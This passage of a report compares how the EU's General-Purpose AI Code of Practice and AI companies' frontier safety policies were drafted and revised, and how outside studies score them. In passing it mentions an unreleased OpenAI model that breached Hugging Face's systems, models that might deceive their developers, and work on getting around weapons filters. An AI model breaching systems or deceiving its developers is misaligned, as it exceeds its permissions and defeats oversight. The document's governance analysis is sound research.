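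Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment in meetings and in writing. They sent 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The drafters also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, and received legal advice from the AI Office.

Unlike the members of an ISO committee, the participants had no vote on the text, so the drafters' training could influence it more. But companies could refuse to sign the code. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report that companies, particularly foreign ones, strongly opposed strict measures and repeatedly said they would not sign. This gave them some of the power that industry members of the High-Level Expert Group had when they reportedly threatened to leave.

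### The dispute over access

Companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that had counted JTC 21's members, complained that industry was getting privileged access.

The European Commission had already defended the arrangement in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), explaining that the code was mainly addressed to model providers. It also promised to share the minutes with all participants. Its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) added that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

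These steps answer only part of the complaint. Minutes let a consumer group read a company's argument, but the group can't respond until after the chairs have heard it. According to Torchio and Goodger, experts in the working groups also reported a distinct lack of transparency by the Commission from around the third draft. Outsiders therefore know least about the months when the final text took shape.

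The explanations in the second draft show that companies' objections had some effect, although companies could have raised the same points in writing. Four of the explanations mention concerns from model providers. The first draft, for example, required companies to send the AI Office a safety report before deciding to release a model. Providers worried that this might imply that they needed approval, so the drafters made the report due when the model reaches the market. Torchio and Goodger criticise the same timing in the final code, because regulators might discover a new danger too late.

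None of the explanations attributes a change to engineers, lawyers or any other profession among the drafters, though one mentions companies' legal departments. The first draft required the report a company sent to the AI Office to match the one it used internally. Some respondents objected that legal departments might then insist on strict approval before staff could research a risk, and the drafters removed the requirement.

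Other provisions may have been removed for legal reasons. The second draft had a detailed commitment on protecting whistleblowers, which the final text lacks. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety drafters mentioned "challenging legal constraints" and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for whistleblowers. They evidently still wanted better protection, so the omission is unlikely to reflect a change in their views.

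### Four provisions in four versions

The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the second draft, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final text.

| Provision | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Promised, but none written | 65 on copyright and safety | None | None |
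| External assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required for some risks | Required unless the model is safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
| Named systemic risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Acceptable risk | Company sets an "intolerable" level, but can cite benefits to proceed | Company sets an "unacceptable" level, on a common scale "where possible" | Company sets its own criteria | Company sets and justifies its own criteria |

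The drafters planned to attach key performance indicators to the code's measures so that companies and the AI Office could tell whether a company had carried them out. They said they didn't have time to write any for the first draft. Five weeks later they had written 65, 25 of them with a numerical target. One target was that 80% of the evaluations a company used for the highest tier of risk should be "state-of-the-art", meaning most AI safety researchers would accept them as among the best available.

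Assessors could easily disagree about what most researchers would accept. A company could also meet the target by dropping evaluations that weren't state-of-the-art. With seven state-of-the-art evaluations out of ten, it would miss the target, at 70%. If it dropped two of the other three, it would pass with seven out of eight, or 87.5%, despite having less evidence.

Another indicator set a target for the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities: 75% of the hours spent on its largest non-safety project. If that project took 10,000 hours, the company would need 7,500 hours of safety work to meet the target, but it could halve that number by splitting the project into two equal ones.

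The drafters dropped all the indicators in March. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and had focused on streamlining and simplifying the code. LexisNexis (2025) says the result gives companies more room in how they achieve the code's safety aims. Lack of time doesn't explain the deletion well, because the indicators had already been written, although checking that they worked would have taken longer than writing them. The drafters may have decided that a bad indicator was worse than none, as NIST's measurement scientists might have, or they may have given way to companies, and their published reasons fit both explanations.

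Most of the numbers left in the final safety chapter are deadlines. A company must confirm its safety framework (the code's name for a frontier safety policy) at least two weeks before a model reaches the market. It has two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. An outsider with the records can easily check whether the company met these deadlines, but that doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

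### External assessment became harder to avoid

The clause on external assessment is not simply a case of companies weakening the text. The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment. The drafters hadn't decided what was sufficient or who counted as an appropriate evaluator, and asked participants for advice.

Some participants responded that the requirements should be stricter, while others thought assessment should be voluntary. Providers said the market for outside assessors was still young and feared that the clause could amount to a system of prior approval.

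The drafters responded in December with a narrower, more precise clause that was easier to check. A company now needed an outside assessor for a given risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself or couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market. The drafters also listed the qualifications an assessor needed, including knowledge of the risk and sufficient independence from the company.

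In March the drafters made the external assessment requirement stricter again. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the code's safeguards had become "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed the changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. Under the final text, outside evaluators must test a model unless it is similarly safe to an existing one or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

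That example closely matches a proposal from interface, a European think tank. Its *Position Statement*, written during the final drafting round, asked for external assessment by default, with exemptions only after a four-week search. Others may have suggested the same period, but the match shows that proposals from outside industry could last until the end of drafting.

Companies could still exploit the exception for similarly safe models, because they are the first to judge whether a model is similar. Torchio and Goodger think commercial pressure may limit this, since companies like to present each release as different from the last.

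### Which risks made the list

The first draft listed six risks for companies to treat as systemic: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In December the drafters merged automated research into "loss of human oversight". In March they took discrimination off the main list, leaving the four risks that the final text names. Companies must still analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents or harm to mental health, are systemic.

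In the second draft, the drafters explained how they had chosen the risks. They considered severity, speed and other factors, including whether model developers could assess a risk and whether anyone had shown how to do so. The available measurement methods therefore influenced which risks companies had to address, as well as how precisely the drafters could write about them.

Difficulty of measurement could also help explain why the drafters dropped discrimination from the list. Discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, for instance to sort job applications, and the developer may never see that use. Another possible reason is that the Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate too. Critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests ahead of human rights.

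The drafters' specialisms may also have mattered. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group reduced AI beyond human control to a footnote, while the code's drafters, several of whom specialised in advanced AI, kept loss of control on every list. But AI had advanced a great deal between the two documents. The drafters also favoured risks that international reports already recognised, so a different group following the same criteria might have chosen loss of control too.

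### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the first draft, each company had to define a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. If its own rules required it to stop developing a model, it could continue after adding better safeguards or presenting "a cost-benefit analysis". This left a large loophole, because a company could argue that a model's commercial or scientific benefits outweighed an intolerable risk.

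The drafters removed that option in December. That month's draft required companies to bring the risk below the unacceptable level before proceeding and called for risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. In March the drafters instead had each company compare its results with criteria it had set in advance. In comments titled *EU AI Act*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face welcomed the greater openness about how companies decide to release a model.

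The final text requires a company to describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and the tiers it uses must be measurable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. Two companies can still set very different limits, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, but signatories of the code must justify theirs to the AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

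The code's drafters included leading AI scientists, and they still left companies to set the limit in this provision. The need to win a consensus vote can't explain that choice, because the drafters didn't face one here. More plausible reasons are that measurement is immature and that companies are free not to sign.

### The lawyers' chapter and the scientists' chapter

The European Commission describes the code's three chapters as "separately authored". Peukert and Castets-Renard, both legal scholars, wrote the copyright chapter, while the nine scientists and policy specialists from the other working groups wrote the safety chapter. Both teams worked for the AI Office on the same timetable, and their chapters have the same legal effect. Comparing the two chapters therefore holds constant several influences that usually vary with the drafters' profession.

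The second draft shows the largest difference.

| Part of the second draft | Indicators | With a numerical target |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 16 | 0 |
| Safety: frameworks, risk assessment and technical measures | 26 | 25 |
| Safety: governance | 23 | 0 |

The governance part complicates what otherwise looks like strong support for the idea that scientists write numbers and lawyers don't. A doctoral researcher in computer science helped write it, but none of its indicators had a target of this kind either. Several did set a time limit, such as 30 days for giving outside assessors access to a model. Percentages are seldom useful for governance matters such as who is responsible for risk and how staff can report concerns.

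The copyright indicators had fewer numbers but were no harder to check. One called for "a single document" on the company's copyright policy, and another for the name and purpose of each new or modified web crawler, a program that collects pages from the internet. Two assessors would probably agree on whether a company had supplied these, but might well disagree on whether 80% of its evaluations were state of the art. However, a company with an excellent policy document can still train on pirated books.

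The lawyers often gave companies discretion. In December, six of the 11 copyright measures required only "reasonable" steps or "best efforts". The first draft had required companies to ensure that they had lawful access to protected works, which the second reduced to "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it. The safety drafters relied on phrases such as "state-of-the-art", "as appropriate" and "sufficient". These phrases leave companies at least as much discretion, and courts have far more experience deciding what is reasonable than judging AI evaluations.

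The copyright text also became more precise in places. The December draft required companies to take reasonable measures to avoid crawling "widely known" piracy websites. The final chapter instead refers to sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers, so a company can no longer excuse itself by saying it didn't consider a site widely known. Meanwhile, the percentages were removed from the safety chapter, so by July 2025 the lawyers had written some of the code's clearest tests.

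Another is the rule that crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can list the pages they should not visit. The owner can check the site's records for a crawler that ignored the file, provided the crawler identifies itself accurately. Few rules in the safety chapter are as easy for an outsider to check, since the company holds most of the evidence about a model's dangers. The AI Office relies heavily on the company's own reports, although external evaluators provide some independent evidence.

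Torchio and Goodger point out that the copyright rules largely concern web crawling, while companies can also train on data from connected devices or from users of their own platforms. The second draft had included a separate measure on datasets acquired from third parties.

### Why the subject still gets in the way

The two teams started from different legal requirements. The Act requires providers to have "a policy to comply" with copyright law, and it requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools". The safety chapter would therefore have had to cover tests, and the copyright chapter policies, even if the lawyers and scientists had swapped chapters.

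The copyright drafters could refer to an existing web protocol and court decisions, whereas the safety drafters had few established tests. Demanding requirements were more realistic in the safety chapter because its drafters assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to meet its obligations, while the copyright chapter covers small developers.

One copyright measure is a better test of whether the drafters' profession affected what they specified, because they could have used a number. The measure called for companies to make best efforts to stop a model from reproducing works it was trained on. Researchers can estimate how often a model does this by giving it the opening of a text and counting how often it continues word for word. A scientist might have set a limit of 1 in 10,000 attempts, but the indicator in the second draft called only for documentation of the company's measures.

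Legal training could explain that choice. A single copied passage may infringe copyright, so a lawyer might see a permitted rate as permission to break the law occasionally. But Oliver and Bommasani, who both work on AI, were also in the working group when it published this draft. They may have agreed with the wording or left it to the lawyers.

The comparison suggests that profession may influence what drafters propose first, but it gives little reason to think the influence lasts. The safety drafters wrote 25 numerical targets and removed them all within three months, although neither their training nor their subject had changed. Feedback from participants or the drafters' own doubts could explain the removal.

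### Who signed

Most large Western developers signed the code. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must therefore show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The safety chapter is the more demanding of the two, requiring evaluations, reports and outside testing, so a simple preference for lighter requirements would not explain xAI's choice. A copyright commitment may worry a developer more because rightsholders can sue over training data, while few outsiders could sue over a weak risk assessment.

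In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. They could not yet judge whether it reduced risk, because companies had only just begun to apply it.

The safety drafters recommended regular reviews of the code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Torchio and Goodger expect the first review by 2027 at the latest. They want the revised code to require interim safety reports before a model's release and to restore the protections for whistleblowers. They also want the Commission to adopt rules for drafting such codes, since EU law doesn't regulate the process and leaves much of it to the Commission's discretion.

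The drafters intended the code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, so JTC 21 had had no occasion to rewrite the thirteen experts' text under its own rules.

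## The drafting record of AI companies' own safety policies

Each company that signs the EU code must write a safety framework, but the leading developers began writing such documents in 2023. A company's drafters don't need other companies or countries to vote for its frontier safety policy. They can be as precise as their employer allows, and the employer can change the text later. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy and given reasons for most of the changes, but it seldom says who asked for a change.

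### A proposal from people who test models

The idea of responsible scaling policies came largely from ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer say which AI abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. Anthropic's first policy had taken effect a week before that paper, on 19 September 2023, after the group had consulted several parties about the idea.

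METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the proposal's content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with helping with its framing and language. Christiano trained as a theoretical computer scientist. Karnofsky, who has a degree in social studies, co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. Someone who was neither an engineer nor a lawyer therefore helped shape the early wording.

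The proposal calls for "specific observations" that would show it was unsafe to continue, as one would expect from people who design tests. But METR also warned that the science of such tests was very new, and that the tests might miss dangers or repeatedly give false alarms.

METR wanted to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. A conditional promise can attract both sides even when it is precise, because they expect different test results. The EU's High-Level Expert Group, by contrast, had won broad support by leaving "trustworthy AI" vague. Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that such policies offered a concrete first step, which calls for a pause lacked. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), elifland's list of posts on the subject, includes an opposing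 one titled "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

METR's original proposal included an exception for competition. A company might continue its work in some scenarios if other developers' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Companies later wrote weaker exceptions, but because the idea came from the proposal, its presence in a policy is poor evidence that lawyers or sales managers overruled the safety researchers.

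### From a dangerous ability to a decision

The policies differ in their terms but share a mechanism. Here is how it would work for biological weapons.

1. **Capability threshold.** The company describes an ability that would call for stronger protection, such as significantly helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon.
2. **Evaluation.** It tests whether a model has this ability or is close to having it.
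3. **Required safeguard.** If so, the company must add protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.
4. **Decision.** Senior staff judge whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide. At OpenAI an internal safety group advises the company's leaders.
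5. **Exception.** The policy may let the company proceed with weaker safeguards in some circumstances, for instance if a rival has already released a similar model without them.

Assessors can exercise discretion at every step. Suppose novices complete 20% of a harmless practice task with internet access alone and 32% with the model's help. Two assessors could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether an increase of 12 percentage points is "significant" help.

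### Who signed the texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names no authors. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started out as a biologist. Jared Kaplan, who became responsible scaling officer in October 2024, is a theoretical physicist. These people formally answer for the text, but others may have drafted it.

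OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when Aleksander Madry, an MIT computer scientist, led its preparedness team. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Three people signed the announcement: Anca Dragan, who trained in robotics; Allan Dafoe, a political scientist; and Helen King, a senior manager. Their signatures don't show who wrote which threshold.

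### How Anthropic's numbers disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained several numbers, and the October 2024 revision relaxed or removed many of them.

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between full assessments | Three months of improvements | Six months of improvements |
| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | 1% of computing power | Enough to match a likely attacker's effort |
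| Safety margin before a threshold | Sixfold growth in effective computing power | An informal estimate |
| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | Company argues that the model is far enough from the threshold |

The sixfold margin was meant to keep a model from crossing a threshold between assessments. If a model passed its tests, a successor with up to six times the effective computing power should still have been below the threshold. Anthropic said evaluation science was not mature enough to support a precise margin, and that specific methods go out of date.

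Anthropic also checked how well it had followed the first version of its policy, and its change log lists several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It completed one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and did not design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that the risk was minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better.

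The three-day delay is easy to detect only because the original clause was measurable. Anthropic said it doubled the interval because rushed tests are worse tests. That reason is plausible, but a critic could reply that the company missed its target and then loosened it. The log is consistent with both readings, and in either case the company approved a change it stood to gain from.

The scientists who drafted the EU code also wrote numerical targets and soon withdrew them. But Anthropic's staff had tried using their numbers before withdrawing them, so immature measurement is a more convincing explanation in Anthropic's case, at least for the safety margin.

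### The insiders who dropped out of scope

ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" for safeguards, includes protection against theft of a model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves the standard had to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that range, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

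Suppose a foreign government bribes an engineer to copy the weights using ordinary methods. Under the old wording the company's security had to protect against this engineer, but under the new wording it didn't.

Anthropic gave two reasons. The biological threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a general method of defeating the filters than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to significantly affect the risk. Safety staff could well have made these arguments, which are about security and biology.

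Eight days after the new version took effect, Anthropic announced it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Critics saw the company as weakening a standard just before it had to meet it. The timing supports them, although a company preparing to apply a standard is also likely to find parts it considers unnecessary. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in the log, but a reader who saw only the name "ASL-3" would not have known its meaning had changed.

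### The 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current text says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

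Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on advanced models. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Earlier versions of the policy already let it lower its safeguards in some cases if a rival acted recklessly, so the rewrite enlarged an existing exception.

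Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.

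The gap between these situations is wide. For example, three companies might be about to build such models, with strong safeguards at Anthropic and one competitor but not at the other. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not every competitor would be careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but if it considered a pause and decided against one, an outsider couldn't call that a breach.

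The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run since April. The goal is fairly measurable, but Anthropic assessed its own result.

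In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also values the new reports, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. But it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Could an outsider tell that AI research had doubled in speed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks measurable because it contains a number. One way to reach it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at double the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

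Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that the rate of progress itself had to double. Version 3.4, from July 2026, excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would otherwise have fallen to half its usual rate, AI that restored it to normal would not meet the threshold, even though it had doubled the rate. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

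The company's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the policy's example, that would be about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, a difference that no measurement in this field could reliably detect.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded in November, from public documents alone, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra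 works at METR but did not take part in the review.

Readers without special access had little evidence to judge by. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw that evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it. Secrecy and immature measurement both made the acceleration hard to assess, so a better-drafted clause would have solved only part of the problem.

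On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But they expose a possible loophole. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses this threshold. If only expected future models meet the threshold, Anthropic may not yet need a review unless the Trust asks for one. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

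Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development, but no pause. Yet Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A company with discretion can therefore do more than its plan says, as well as less. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. A separate framework on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

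### OpenAI and the riskier rival

OpenAI's 2023 framework scored models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the two lower levels and concentrated on high and critical risks, for which it requires safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI also stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, on which recent models had already reached medium. Under the old rule, a high score for persuasion would have blocked a release unless safeguards brought it back down.

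In the same update, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so, it would have to first confirm that the risk had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

If OpenAI's filters stopped 950 of every 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stopped 500, OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 600 and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that anyone it refused would use the rival's model instead. That argument fails if the rival later improves its filters or withdraws its model, and the clause as announced doesn't specify when OpenAI would restore the old level.

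OpenAI presented the clause as a response to a changing industry. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for comment. OpenAI's clause sets a lower bar than METR's 2023 exception. METR wanted a developer to have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and to admit that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI has to announce an adjustment, but it can still maintain that the overall risk hasn't meaningfully risen.

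OpenAI's threshold for critical cybersecurity risk is easier to test than Anthropic's threshold for research. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes it as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing each stage. An attack either works on a given system or it doesn't, so two assessors with the same model and targets should often agree, though they might disagree about how many systems count as "many". An ordinary customer couldn't run the test properly because the released model's safeguards would block the attempts.

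OpenAI decided that its Astra model met this threshold, the first time it had put any model at the critical level. In August, it had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the evidence was preliminary. A company can evidently declare that its own model has crossed a threshold even when doing so leads to stronger safeguards, but outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI for the timing.

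By then OpenAI was revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August, after the assessment of Astra and an incident in which another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. This time an accident and a test result created the pressure for change, regardless of the drafters' training.

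It is unclear who is doing the rewriting. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How Google DeepMind changed a threshold

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and again that September. The February revision recommended a level of security for each threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. The company also said that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a condition like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics had complained that the original version described intentions more than commitments, and this condition gave them further grounds for that complaint.

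Google DeepMind's September revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation and reworded others. One threshold for cyber attacks had applied when a model cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. It now applies when the model helps enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company said it wanted its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment.

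Under the old wording, an assessor could compare two skilled teams attacking a practice network. If the team without the model used $1 million worth of time and equipment and the team with it used $90,000 worth, the model would have crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, the assessor must also estimate how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do. These estimates are closer to what the public cares about, since an attack does harm only if someone launches it. But they are much harder to check, and Google DeepMind holds the best evidence about its own unreleased models.

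### Who asked for the changes

The public record identifies a few influences on these policies. Anthropic says that readers pointed out the two ambiguities it corrected in version 3.1. METR had a clearer effect on the company's risk reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). Outside evaluators can influence a company's documents if the company gives them access.

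Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews in April 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not used it for the August report. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's stock market filing, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust's formal role in approving policy changes is therefore weak evidence that it shaped them.

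Lawyers' contributions are even harder to trace. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to concentrate on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of the company's approach to specific regulations. OpenAI says this approach draws on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and METR's proposal, so work by management-system specialists, measurement scientists and model testers has fed into one company document. The document's announcement lists only OpenAI as the author.

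Comparing this document with the Preparedness Framework could help show how having legal effect changes what a text says, because both cover the same company and models. The comparison would be much better if OpenAI disclosed whether the same people wrote both.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The Forum publishes its reports under its own name and draws on experts from its member companies, so readers can't tell the profession, or even the employer, of whoever wrote a given passage.

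Its 2025 reports on frontier safety policies explain how a company might choose thresholds, test for dangerous abilities and check its safeguards. They are more specific than ethical principles but let each member set its own limits. Companies that disagree about how to define a threshold can all accept a report that describes several options, much as national delegations can all accept wording such as "an appropriate level".

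A shared threshold would help the members more than another description of their practices. Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their exceptions by pointing to what less careful rivals might do, and a shared threshold would make those rivals easier to identify. Somebody other than the companies would still need to apply it. Anthropic's policy suggests that standards bodies and auditors could review companies' safety arguments until governments do.

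## Studies that score the finished texts

Most frontier safety policies don't name their drafters, but outsiders can still score the wording. The studies described here show which companies' policies are vague and on which subjects. None relates its scores to the drafters' training.

### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria cover identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governance, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. On each criterion a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the policy doesn't mention the subject and 100% means it is exemplary.

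Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

All 12 companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. None scored more than 10% on setting numerical limits on how often safeguards may fail, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's filters succeed. A policy that combined the best answers would score only 39% on deciding how much risk is acceptable, which was the weakest area by that measure.

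TIME reported that SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, ranged from 0 out of 5 for xAI to 2.2 for Anthropic. They aren't comparable with the newer ratings, because SaferAI used to consider everything a company had published and now considers only its safety policy.

A low score can reflect a disagreement about which risks matter. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on such risks immature. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes nine features that the 12 policies share but gives no scores. It notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields and don't focus solely on catastrophes.

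METR also singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But SaferAI gave xAI only 16% and Magic 11%, so using benchmarks was not enough to earn a high score. For example, xAI got 0% for its protections against model theft because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

### From a clause to a mark

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company checks that its safeguards still work. In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind promised that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the September version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

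Stelling and colleagues gave the September version 50% on this criterion, which on their scale means that it covers the subject moderately well but has important gaps. They gave it credit for being unusually explicit about monitoring safeguards. But they score discretionary wording lower than firm promises, and "may" and "if deemed necessary" leave the decision to the company. Google DeepMind also didn't promise to stress-test its safeguards periodically.

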